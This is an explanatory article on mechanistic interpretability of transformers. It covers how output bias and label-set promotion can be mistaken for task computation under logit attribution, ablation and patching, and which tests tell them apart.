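# Output bias and answer-promoting components in transformers: how they can be mistaken for task computation

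## What does it mean for part of a transformer to promote an answer?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Given some text, it assigns a score to every word or word fragment that might come next, and a higher score makes the model more likely to produce that word or fragment. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithms a trained network runs, often look for the parts of a model that raise the score of the right answer on some task. Those parts may not work out the answer from the input. For example, a part that raises the score of "yes" by the same amount whatever the question will raise the right answer's score on every question whose answer is "yes". This constant increase is an output bias.

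The example is the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out in some detail how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, does it. The task suits this kind of study because a simple rule solves it: list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. On 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, since many other words could also follow. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for the same model, using a different measure of accuracy. A model's measured performance depends a good deal on which answers one compares.

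### From text to scores

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2). It then looks up a list of numbers for each token, a vector called the token's embedding. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. At any depth, the vector therefore equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and nearly everything below depends on its being a sum.

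Transformers alternate between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text, using several attention heads that work in parallel (twelve per layer in GPT-2 small). Each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, then adds a transformed copy of the content at the heavily weighted positions to the current position. Separate parameters determine where a head "attends" and what it copies from there. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a single number from the residual stream, multiplies its own fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. Because heads and neurons all add their outputs, one can treat any head, neuron, or whole MLP layer as a separate component.

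After the last layer the model compares the vector at the final position (the position of "to", in the example) with the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the two vectors, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is that token's logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. With $z_y$ for the logit of token $y$,

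$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that a logit therefore has no absolute scale. Only the difference between two tokens' logits is meaningful, and the ratio of their probabilities is $e$ raised to that difference. GPT-2 small's average logit difference between the right and the wrong name was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

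### Splitting a logit into contributions

Write $\mathbf{o}_c$ for the output of component $c$ at the final position, counting the embedding as one more component, and $\mathbf{u}_y$ for the unembedding vector of token $y$. The final vector is the sum of the outputs, so

$$z_y = \Big(\sum_c \mathbf{o}_c\Big)\cdot \mathbf{u}_y = \sum_c \mathbf{o}_c \cdot \mathbf{u}_y .$$

Each term on the right is one component's direct logit attribution, which is the amount that the component's output by itself adds to the logit of $y$.

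Just before the unembedding, the model normalises the final vector by subtracting the mean of its entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned rescaling and offset. The standard deviation depends on all the components at once, so strictly speaking none of them has a contribution of its own. Researchers usually handle this by running the model, recording the standard deviation and treating it as a constant. The remaining operations are linear, and one can fold them into $\mathbf{u}_y$, apart from a fixed offset for each token, which belongs to no component. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) instead leaves normalisation out of the sum, and Wang and colleagues used unscaled dot products after finding that the more careful approximations were complicated and gave similar results. Within one prompt, the standard deviation scales every contribution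 by the same factor, so ignoring it does most harm when one compares different prompts.

As a toy example, suppose the residual stream has only two entries and the vocabulary only three tokens, with unembedding vectors (1, 1) for "Mary", (1, −1) for "John" and (−1, 0) for "the". Increasing the first entry raises the logits of both names and lowers the logit of "the", while increasing the second raises the logit of "Mary" and lowers that of "John".

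| Component (invented) | Output | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "to" | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Component A | (1, 2) | 3 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Component B | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Component C | (0, −0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum = final logit | (3.5, 1.5) | 5 | 2 | −3.5 | 3 |

Softmax gives "Mary" about 95% and "John" about 5%. Component B adds 2 to the logits of both names, so it doesn't help choose between them. It promotes a label set, the tokens that could count as answers here. Anyone who looked only at its effect on "Mary" would count it among the components that find the answer.

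The same arithmetic works on real models. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 small the words "A report about the Impressionists". The model assigned a probability of 2.2% to "has" and 0.1% to "have", a logit difference of 3.1. They split that difference further, by input token, and attributed it to "report", the noun the verb has to agree with.

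The logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in the post *interpreting GPT*, stops the sum early by applying the final unembedding to the residual stream after an intermediate layer. It shows the combined contribution of everything up to that layer, while direct logit attribution, as *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) puts it, zooms in on single components. When the logit lens was used on a large GPT-2 model with the phrase "model with 175", the leading token partway through was "million", and a comma later overtook it (the text continues "billion"). In a sentence that called for repeating the word "plasma", "plasma" reached the top only in the very last layers. The post warns that activations probably also hold information that never shows up as a preference among tokens.

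### Changing the model and running it again

Attribution divides the output of a finished run among the model's components. In the other standard methods, researchers change something inside the model and measure the effect on the output.

Ablation removes a component's output by setting it to zero or replacing it with a neutral value. Wang and colleagues used the component's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes whatever varies (which name a head passes on) and keeps whatever is constant (that it passes on a name at all). The choice matters for output bias because if a component adds the same vector on every prompt, its average output is that vector. Replacing the output with the average then changes nothing, whereas setting it to zero removes the vector entirely.

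Activation patching saves a component's output on one prompt, substitutes it for that component's output on a second prompt, and measures how far the answer moves (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In the running example, the second prompt could be "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". If copying one component's output from the original run moves the answer toward "Mary", that output carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Copying from a prompt where the model shows the behaviour into one where it doesn't tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the component is necessary for it. In both cases, patching detects only components that respond to the change between the prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example,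 swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in "… is the leader of" will find components that deal with the two people but miss any that promote countries in general.

A steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If it is added after the last layer, with the normalisation held fixed, it is an output bias, because it shifts a given token's logit by the same amount on every prompt. The effect of a vector added earlier may vary with the question, because the later layers it passes through also depend on the text.

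A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the explanation of a behaviour. To find one, as Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, they choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, decide how finely to divide the model, and then patch away every connection that the metric can spare. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, run with the rest of the model ablated, preserves the full model's behaviour on that metric. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, normalise it as

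$$\frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $m$ is the metric and the corrupted value comes from the whole model on altered prompts. For the indirect-object task they change the second "John" to a third name, which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. A score of 1 means that the circuit recovers everything the alteration destroyed. Wang and colleagues, without that normalisation, report that their circuit of 26 attention heads reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference.

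### Three ways to earn the same attribution

Component A in the invented table adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" and 4 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", so it is an answer-promoting component. We can't tell from this what the component does, and there are at least three possibilities.

Component A may add an output bias. For example, it might output (1, 2) on every sentence of this form, whoever gives the drink to whom. Real transformers also promote tokens in ways that ignore the names. Elhage and colleagues point out that the path from a token's embedding directly to the unembedding can only reflect which tokens tend to follow that one token, as "Obama" follows "Barack". In the running example that token is "to", so this path gives "Mary" the same boost whether John or Mary is the giver.

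A component that promotes an answer may be an answer writer, which passes on to the output a decision made elsewhere in the model. Suppose an attention head copies whatever name it attends to, and earlier components have steered its attention to "Mary". The head's output changes with the question, but it would copy "John" if they had steered its attention there instead. GPT-2 small has heads that fit this description, which Wang and colleagues named Name Mover Heads.

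Component A may instead help decide the answer. Suppose A is an MLP layer, and earlier components have brought to the final position the information that the candidates are John and Mary and that John has occurred twice. A's neurons are the first to combine these two facts, and their combined output promotes "Mary".

In all three cases, the component's output on this prompt is (1, 2) and the attribution is 3. The formula uses only the component's output and the token's unembedding vector, not how the component produced that output. We would therefore expect a large positive attribution to the correct token in any of the three cases.

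Attribution also tends to credit whichever component acts last. A stripped-down model that the primer by Ferrando and colleagues uses shows why. Take two heads in successive layers, each reduced to a single matrix, $W_1$ and $W_2$, acting on an input vector $\mathbf{x}$, with unembedding $U$. Multiplying out the layers gives

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{x}U + \mathbf{x}W_1U + \mathbf{x}W_2U + \mathbf{x}W_1W_2U .$$

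The last term depends on both heads, since the second head transforms what the first one wrote. Direct logit attribution credits all of it to the second head and leaves the first with $\mathbf{x}W_1U$, which may be close to zero. The imbalance is greater in GPT-2 small, where some heads turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" but need not promote any name themselves. Direct logit attribution can therefore be almost zero for a component that does much to determine the answer.

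It helps to write a component's attribution to the "Mary" minus "John" difference on prompt $x$ as two parts,

$$a_c(x) = b_c + v_c(x),$$

where $b_c$ is the output bias, the average over a set of prompts that share a format and differ in content, and $v_c(x)$ is the input-dependent contribution. One prompt gives one number, which cannot fix two unknowns. Add the version in which Mary gives the drink and the right answer is "John". A component that is pure bias still contributes +4 toward "Mary", now the wrong answer, while an answer writer or a component that helps decide would swing to something like −4. The second prompt cannot tell those two apart, because both follow the question; for that one has to know what information reached the component. Nor does a component have to be purely one thing. If A contributed +4 on the original sentence and −1 on the swapped one, it would have a bias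 of 1.5 toward "Mary" and an input-dependent contribution of 2.5 toward whichever name is right.

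## How can a constant push toward an answer look like success at a task?

A component that contributes only output bias can still raise a test score from 0 to 100%, and some constant pushes improve the score even on a carefully balanced test. The effect depends on which score is used and on what the rest of the model is doing.

### Why a constant drops out of the average logit difference

The split into bias and input-dependent contribution extends from two names to any number of answers. For a task with $K$ possible answers, write $a(y,x)$ for a component's direct logit attribution to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. Then

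$$a(y,x) = b(y) + v(y,x),$$

with $b(y)$ again the average over the prompts. That average should run over prompts on which each answer is right equally often. Suppose a component adds 2.2 to the yes-minus-no margin (the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no") when the right answer is "yes", and 1.8 when it is "no". Balanced prompts give a bias of 2.0 and an input-dependent contribution of +0.2 or −0.2. If we had averaged over the "yes" prompts alone, we would have found a bias of 2.2 and no input-dependent contribution at all.

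A natural measure of success is the logit of the correct answer, $y^*$, minus the mean logit of the other $K-1$ answers. Let $\bar b$ be the mean of $b(y)$ over all $K$ answers. The biases toward the wrong answers sum to $K\bar b - b(y^*)$, so on one prompt the output bias adds

$$b(y^*) - \frac{K\bar b - b(y^*)}{K-1} = \frac{K}{K-1}\big(b(y^*) - \bar b\big).$$

This may be positive or negative. But if each answer is correct on $1/K$ of the prompts, then $b(y^*)$ averages to $\bar b$ over the prompts, so the expression averages to exactly zero, however large the biases are.

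For example, suppose a component always adds 2 to the logit of "A" in a four-option test, and we measure the correct letter's logit minus the average of the other three. The component contributes +2 when "A" is right and −2/3 when another letter is right. If each letter is right a quarter of the time, these contributions cancel. If "A" is right on 40% of the questions and each other letter on 20%, the component's average contribution is +0.4, even though it does nothing to work out the answer.

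*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of multiple-choice answering in the model Chinchilla, uses almost the same measure. It takes a component's effect on the correct letter and subtracts the component's mean effect on all four letters, including the correct one. The result is three quarters of the difference above, so a constant cancels there too.

The proof requires a balanced test and a score that is linear in the logits, which accuracy and probability are not. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the same change in a logit can change the probability a lot or a little, depending on the starting point. With two possible answers, adding 1 to the margin raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 73%, but from 0.7% to only 1.8%. Accuracy changes only when a margin crosses zero.

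### When the right answer is always the same

Put the component that adds 2.2 or 1.8 into a model whose other parts give a margin of −1 on every prompt.

| Right answer | Margin from the rest | Component adds | Final margin | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | −1 | 2.2 | 1.2 | "no" | "yes" |
| "no" | −1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | "no" | "yes" |

On a test where every right answer is "yes", accuracy goes from 0 to 100%. On a balanced test it stays at 50%, because the model has gone from always answering "no" to always answering "yes". A flat push of 2 would have done the same, so the jump doesn't depend on the 0.4 difference between the component's pushes on the two kinds of prompt. The average logit difference on a balanced test is less misleading. The component adds 2.2 to the correct-minus-wrong difference on "yes" prompts and −1.8 on "no" prompts, which averages to 0.2,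 the component's input-dependent contribution alone.

It is easy to build an all-"yes" test by collecting only examples of the behaviour one wants. The stereotype benchmark BBQ contains ambiguous questions that don't give enough information to pick out a person or group, so the right answer is always the "unknown" option. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, show that the published bias score for these questions multiplies how often the model picks a group by how far those picks lean toward the stereotype. A model that always chooses "unknown" therefore gets a perfect score of zero.

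Li and colleagues applied a common kind of steering to a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and the score on ambiguous questions fell in all eleven categories. BBQ also has questions that supply the missing information, so "unknown" is wrong. The score on these questions, which leaves out "unknown" answers, fell in only eight categories, and in four of those it had started below zero and so moved away from neutral. In a check on six categories, steering switched 23.1% of the ambiguous questions and 20.8% of the answerable ones to "unknown". A general push toward "unknown" would be expected to produce such similar rates. Unlike the invented example, this steering removes part of the model's activations instead of adding a fixed vector, and its effect can vary with the prompt. The pattern also didn't appear in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, where the ambiguous score didn't move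 but the score on answerable questions fell in all six categories tested.

Steering experiments with lettered options run a similar risk. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that vectors often work better when the desired option has a particular letter, and that the letter differs between datasets. If the desired option always had that letter, a push toward the letter would look like an effect on the behaviour.

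### Promoting every possible answer

Balancing the right answers does not help when a component promotes the whole label set. Suppose a prompt asks for the sentiment of a favourable film review, and the leading tokens have these logits:

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "positive" (correct) | 2.0 | 11% | 5.0 | 51% |
| "negative" | 1.5 | 7% | 4.5 | 31% |
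| "the" | 4.0 | 82% | 4.0 | 19% |

The component adds 3 to the logits of both labels. The model's top token changes from "the" to the correct answer, whose probability among these three tokens rises more than fourfold. Yet the logit for "positive" is 0.5 higher than the logit for "negative" both before and after.

If the model is then given an unfavourable review, with the two labels' logits swapped, adding 3 to both again makes the correct label the top token. On a balanced test of reviews like these two, accuracy would rise from 0 to 100%, although the component adds the same amount to both labels on every review. In the notation of the proof, $b(y^*)$ equals $\bar b$ on every prompt, so the component's effect on the logit difference is zero on each one, not only on average. If the rest of the model had given the wrong label a logit 0.5 higher than the correct label's, the same push would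 have made the model output the wrong label instead of "the".

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend excluding such components by comparing the logits of two candidate answers, as the "Mary" minus "John" column did for Component B. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) extend the comparison to several labels, because a head that raises the correct label's logit may also raise those of the incorrect labels. Such a head promotes the possible answers without distinguishing which of them fits the text.

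### Sensitivity and criterion

A constant can also raise accuracy when the model already separates the right cases from the wrong ones but its answers do not reflect this. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, has terms for this. In the theory, an observer receives evidence on each trial and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence on trials with a signal and on trials without one. The criterion, written $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

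One can estimate both from the hit rate $H$ (how often the observer says "yes" when it should) and the false-alarm rate $F$ (how often it says "yes" when it should not). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use the standard formulas

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A positive $c$ means reluctance to say "yes". The formulas assume that the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread in both kinds of trial.

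For a model that answers "yes" or "no", the evidence is the yes-minus-no margin and the threshold is zero. Adding a constant shifts every margin equally, so it changes the criterion but not the distance between the group of questions whose right answer is "yes" and the group whose right answer is "no". Suppose the margins in each group have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of −2 in the "yes" group and −4 in the "no" group. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two groups.

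| Constant added | Hits | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 51% | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 74% | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 99.997% | 97.7% | 51% | 2 | −3 |

A push of 3 raises the model's accuracy on a balanced test from near chance to 84% without improving the separation between "yes" and "no" cases. In every row, a random "yes" case has a higher margin than a random "no" case 92% of the time. This proportion is the AUC (area under the curve), and adding a constant can't change it because the margins stay in the same order.

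In the row for a push of 2, the component makes the model say "yes" on half of the cases where it should and almost never where it shouldn't, because the "no" cases started further below the threshold. Few false alarms therefore do not rule out a constant push, though they look like strong evidence that the component responds to the question. This complicates the study of self-reports about injected activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found no rise in "yes" answers to unrelated questions, but the post *Introspection or confusion?* found that in small models the margin rose on a control question as well.

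A real model behaves much like the invented one, but with the offset in the other direction. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid. It answered "yes" every time and so scored 50%. But its yes-minus-no margins separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, and their average lay 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold. Subtracting a constant, fitted on different logical structures from those tested, raised accuracy to 81%. The simple model above predicts these numbers rather well. They measured a $d'$ of 1.72 between the valid and invalid cases, for which the equal-spread formulas give an AUC of 0.89 and a best possible accuracy of 80.5%.

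Four worked examples in the prompt also brought the same model to about 81%, mostly by doing what the constant did. This could be mistaken for learning the task from the examples. The average margin moved to within 0.01 standard deviations of the threshold, while the AUC rose only from 0.88 to 0.89.

Adding a constant to the margins doesn't change their order, so it can reveal only an ordering they already have. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and found that the answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order. A bias toward "human" cannot explain this, because it shifts the criterion equally for all texts and can't make the evidence for "AI" stronger in the human texts than in the AI texts. Adding a constant can't correct the order either. When Villuri and colleagues used arbitrary letters in place of "yes" and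 "no", the margins of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03 in one arrangement, and the fitted constant left accuracy at about 50%.

The same distinction applies when the "yes" response is a refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and counted refusals of unsafe requests as hits. The criterion averaged 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing, and it was lower under the refusing prompts in every model. Sensitivity changed less, and the direction of the change varied across models. If $d'$ stayed at 2.4, this shift in the criterion would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. A test with only unsafe requests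 would not detect the increase in refusals of safe ones.

I would be cautious about reading small changes in $d'$ as changes in ability, because the equal-spread assumption often fails. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found unequal spreads in all three models it examined. If the "yes" cases in the invented example had a standard deviation of 2 and everything else stayed the same, the formula would give a $d'$ of 3 before the push and 1.5 after a push of 3, even though the push doesn't change the order of the margins. The AUC of the margins would stay the same, because it depends only on that order.

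### Cancelling a preference elsewhere in the model

The margins in the examples above may have been far from the threshold because another component pushes the opposite way. Suppose the components that respond to a film review give a positive-minus-negative margin of +1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, while another component always adds −1.5. The final margins are −0.5 and −2.5, so the model always answers "negative" and scores 50%. A new component that always adds 1.5 restores the margins to +1 and −1 and raises accuracy to 100%.

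Setting this new component's output to zero would bring accuracy back down to 50%, which makes it look as important as the components that respond to the review. But the average correct-minus-wrong logit difference is 1 with or without the component, as the proof implies. In a model with no initial preference for "negative", the same component would produce margins of +2.5 and +0.5, and accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

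Such preferences are common in language models. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 favours answers that occur often in the prompt's examples, answers near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in its training data. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, it called nearly 90% of reviews negative. They conclude that these preferences typically amount to a simple shift in the output. For one prompt that leaned toward "positive", raising the probability threshold for that answer from 50% to 68% gave an accuracy of 94%. Raising it this way is equivalent to subtracting about 0.75 from the positive-minus-negative logit difference on every review.

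To estimate the shift without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A" and divided each label's original probability by its probability with "N/A". Apart from the final rescaling, this is the same as subtracting a constant from each label's logit. The correction raised average accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points, but it assumes that "N/A" is neutral, which isn't always true. *Batch Calibration* (2023) notes that when a task asks whether a sentence answers a question, replacing both with "N/A" makes them match, which favours one of the labels. On the logic task above, this kind of correction reached only 56%, compared with 81% for the fitted constant.

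Whether a push helps thus depends on where the model started. Dong and colleagues steered five models toward acting, such as calling a tool, on five benchmarks, and balanced accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 model-benchmark combinations. When they chose the direction and strength of steering from fifty labelled examples of each benchmark, only one combination got worse. On the benchmarks with a fixed answer token, adding a constant to that token's logit did as well as steering in 19 of 20 combinations. The improved scores alone are weak evidence that the steering vector supplied any understanding of when to act.

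### Which cases are mimicry?

A constant push toward "yes" mimics task computation most clearly on a one-sided test, where every right answer is "yes". It gives a perfect score even if no part of the model distinguishes "yes" cases from "no" cases, and it would give a score of zero if every right answer were "no". On a balanced test, a constant push can improve the score by uncovering hidden discrimination or cancelling an opposite bias. This gain reflects a real ability, but the ability belongs to the components that separate the margins rather than the one that shifts them. Promoting the label set is a mixed case. A component that raises both "positive" and "negative" only mimics the choice between them, because other components determine that choice. However, keeping the model to the permitted answers is a modest part of the task, and the component may really perform that part.

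## Which tests separate a constant push from computation on the input?

A constant push and a computed answer can give the same score on one set of prompts. Seven tests distinguish them by changing the questions, the answers, the component or what it is compared with.

| Test | What stays fixed | What points to output bias | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report probability, accuracy and logit difference together | Component and prompts | Probability or accuracy rises, but the average logit difference on balanced prompts doesn't | On an unbalanced test, a push toward one answer also raises the logit difference |
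| Balance, reverse or rename the answers | Component and question format | The gain stays with one answer token, whatever that token means | Unfamiliar labels may make the whole task harder |
| Ask control questions | Intervention and answer format | The margin shifts as much on the control questions | Controls far from the threshold keep their answers |
| Replace the output by its average over balanced prompts | The component's output bias | The behaviour survives | An unbalanced average contains part of the answer |
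| Patch from a prompt with a different answer | The other prompt and the rest of the model | The new answer doesn't come across | A component that only passes the answer on also succeeds |
| Compare with a tuned logit offset | The order of the model's margins | The offset does as well | Equal accuracy can hide different answers |
| Compare with random vectors of equal norm | The size of the disturbance | Nothing directly; if random vectors do as well, any disturbance would do | A vector that only favours "yes" also beats random ones |

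### Which score to report

The test that takes the least work is to compute several scores from the same runs. If a component raises the probability of the right answer, or the accuracy, but leaves the average correct-minus-wrong logit difference near zero on balanced prompts, it changes the model's output without helping the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared these scores on several tasks and recommended the logit difference, partly because it cancels the effect of a head that raises the logits of all names.

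Measuring probability can also hide components that push against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda altered the indirect-object sentences so that the other name became correct, then copied each head's output from the original run into the altered one. In the altered run the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. One head known to oppose the right name lowered it by 0.022, which was too close to the average head's effect to stand out. The same head did stand out on the logit difference, which can fall below zero.

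Different scores can lead to different circuits. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that reads data points and writes a formula for them. They searched for a circuit for the token "log" twice, once preserving accuracy and once preserving the token's logit score. The accuracy-preserving circuit ranked "log" first on 66% of expressions. The logit-preserving circuit never ranked it first, but put it in the top two on 96%.

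The full model ranked "log" first on only 31% of these expressions, less than half as often as the first circuit. Since "log" is the right token for all of them, a search can improve the score by discarding components that push against "log". A circuit that beats the full model on a dataset where the right answer is always the same may have gained only a bias toward that answer. Checking this would require expressions with other right answers.

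### Changing which answer is right

On a balanced test, a researcher should also report the component's effect separately for each correct answer, because the average can hide failures on a few answers.

*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studied how GPT-2 small predicts the third letter of an acronym, and used the usual methods to identify three attention heads. The model tended to fail when the third letter was A or S, and one of these heads was the main source of the errors. That head might have a constant preference for other letters, or it might handle some words badly. Breaking down the results by letter reveals the problem but doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

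Reversing pairs each prompt with one that has the opposite answer, for example by having Mary rather than John give the drink. Renaming keeps the question but changes which tokens stand for the answers, for example by having "yes" mean that a review is negative. A component that always promotes "yes" will still do so, while one that follows the review's meaning will now promote "no" for a favourable review. Researchers can shuffle the answer letters in a multiple-choice question for the same reason.

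Renaming the labels is the riskier of the two changes because the model may not follow the new labels at all. A component that responds to the review in the ordinary format may then have nothing useful to respond to, so it is worth checking that the unmodified model can still do the task with the new labels.

### Asking control questions

Suppose a steering vector raises the yes-minus-no margin on a target question from −3 to +1, so the model now answers "yes". A researcher can check whether the vector simply favours "yes" by adding it while asking unrelated questions in the same format, whose correct answers should stay the same.

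Suppose one control question has the right answer "no" and a margin of −6, and another has "yes" and +5. A constant push of 4 moves the margins to −2 and +9. Neither answer changes, so a researcher who only counted answers would conclude that the vector has no effect on the controls. But both margins rose by 4, which shows that the vector has the same effect everywhere. If it acted only on the target question, the margins would have stayed at −6 and +5.

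The controls need to include questions whose right answer is "yes" and questions whose right answer is "no". An intervention that generally disrupts the model might halve the margin of "yes" over "no" on both, from −6 to −3 on the "no" question and from +5 to +2.5 on the "yes" question. The first change alone looks like a push toward "yes", but the second is a shift toward "no".

The test can miss a push that depends on the question's subject. A vector might favour "yes" on questions about the model's own state and do nothing on questions about geography, so controls for self-reports about injected activations should resemble the target question in both wording and starting margin. Even a plain bias won't shift every margin by exactly the same amount, because later layers can change the effect of a vector added early. A fair test therefore compares the shift on the target question with the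 spread of shifts across many controls.

### Replacing the output by its average

Replacing a component's output with its average over answer-balanced prompts keeps its output bias and removes its input-dependent contribution. The component in the earlier example adds 2.2 to the margin when "yes" is right and 1.8 when "no" is right, and the rest of the model contributes −1. Replacing its output with the average of 2.0 makes every margin +1, so accuracy on an all-"yes" test stays at 100%. Setting its output to zero lowers accuracy to 0%. If a behaviour survives replacement with the average but not with zero, it depended on the constant part of the component's output.

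The reference prompts need to be balanced between "yes" and "no" answers. Suppose another component adds 3 to the margin when "yes" is right and subtracts 3 when "no" is right, so it has no output bias. If "yes" is right on 80% of the reference prompts, the component's average contribution is +1.8. Replacing its output with that average introduces a push toward "yes" and makes the component look partly constant.

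Even a balanced average is neutral only on average, as Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They paired true statements with false ones that differ in a single detail. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, then replacing $a$ by a value $v$ amounts to a "dose" of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v-m)}{a-a'}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between the two statements by setting the neuron to the midpoint of their activations, and −1 gives it its value from the partner. Suppose the neuron's activation is replaced with a dataset average of 2.5. For a pair with activations 5 and 1, the dose is −0.25, which nearly removes the information. For a pair with activations 3.2 and 2.8, the dose is −2.5, which reverses the information and pushes the neuron far beyond the partner's value. Because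 the same replacement can have such different effects, it helps to look at individual pairs as well as the average across pairs.

A researcher should also measure how well the model does after replacing every component under study. When van Breda and Acar replaced the components with their average outputs on altered formulas, the token "add" still ranked in the top three on 99% of expressions, so any proposed circuit for "add" would do well by that measure.

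The result of a test can depend on what replaces a component's output. Conmy and colleagues tested their automatic search on two tiny transformers built to run known programs. The search recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced component outputs with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with outputs from altered inputs. Zeros remove a component's constant output, which is still present when the component runs on altered inputs.

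### Patching from a prompt with a different answer

In this test a researcher patches a component's output from a donor prompt into a run on a recipient prompt that has the same format but a different right answer. With the attribution split as before, into $a(y,x) = b(y) + v(y,x)$, the substitution changes the component's direct contribution to answer $y$ by

$$a(y,x_{\text{donor}}) - a(y,x_{\text{recipient}}) = v(y,x_{\text{donor}}) - v(y,x_{\text{recipient}}).$$

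Activation patching can separate the two by replacing a component's output on a recipient prompt with its output on a donor prompt. The output bias is the same before and after the patch, so it cancels when the two runs are compared. A component that always promotes "Mary" by the same amount contributes the same thing on both prompts, so patching it can't move the answer toward the donor's. If the answer does move that way, the component's output must depend on the prompt.

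That result rules out a purely constant push, but it doesn't show where the model chooses the answer. A component that only writes an answer chosen elsewhere passes this test as easily as one that helps choose it. For example, if a Name Mover head copied "John" on the donor prompt, its output will also promote "John" in the recipient run.

Donors that share the recipient's answer but differ in an intermediate variable can separate some of these cases. An intermediate variable is something the model works out on the way to the answer, such as the position of the name that occurs only once. In the table, the recipient is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary", the second name. The table gives the name the model would output after patching if the patched component alone determined the output.

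| Donor: names in order, and giver | Donor's answer | Always promotes "Mary" | Copies out the chosen name | Carries the position of the answer | Carries which name is repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John, Mary; Mary gives | "John" | "Mary" | "John" | "John" | "John" |
| Mary, John; John gives | "Mary" | "Mary" | "Mary" | "John" | "Mary" |
| Mary, John; Mary gives | "John" | "Mary" | "John" | "Mary" | "John" |
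| John, Anna; John gives | "Anna" | "Mary" | "Anna" | "Mary" | "Mary" |

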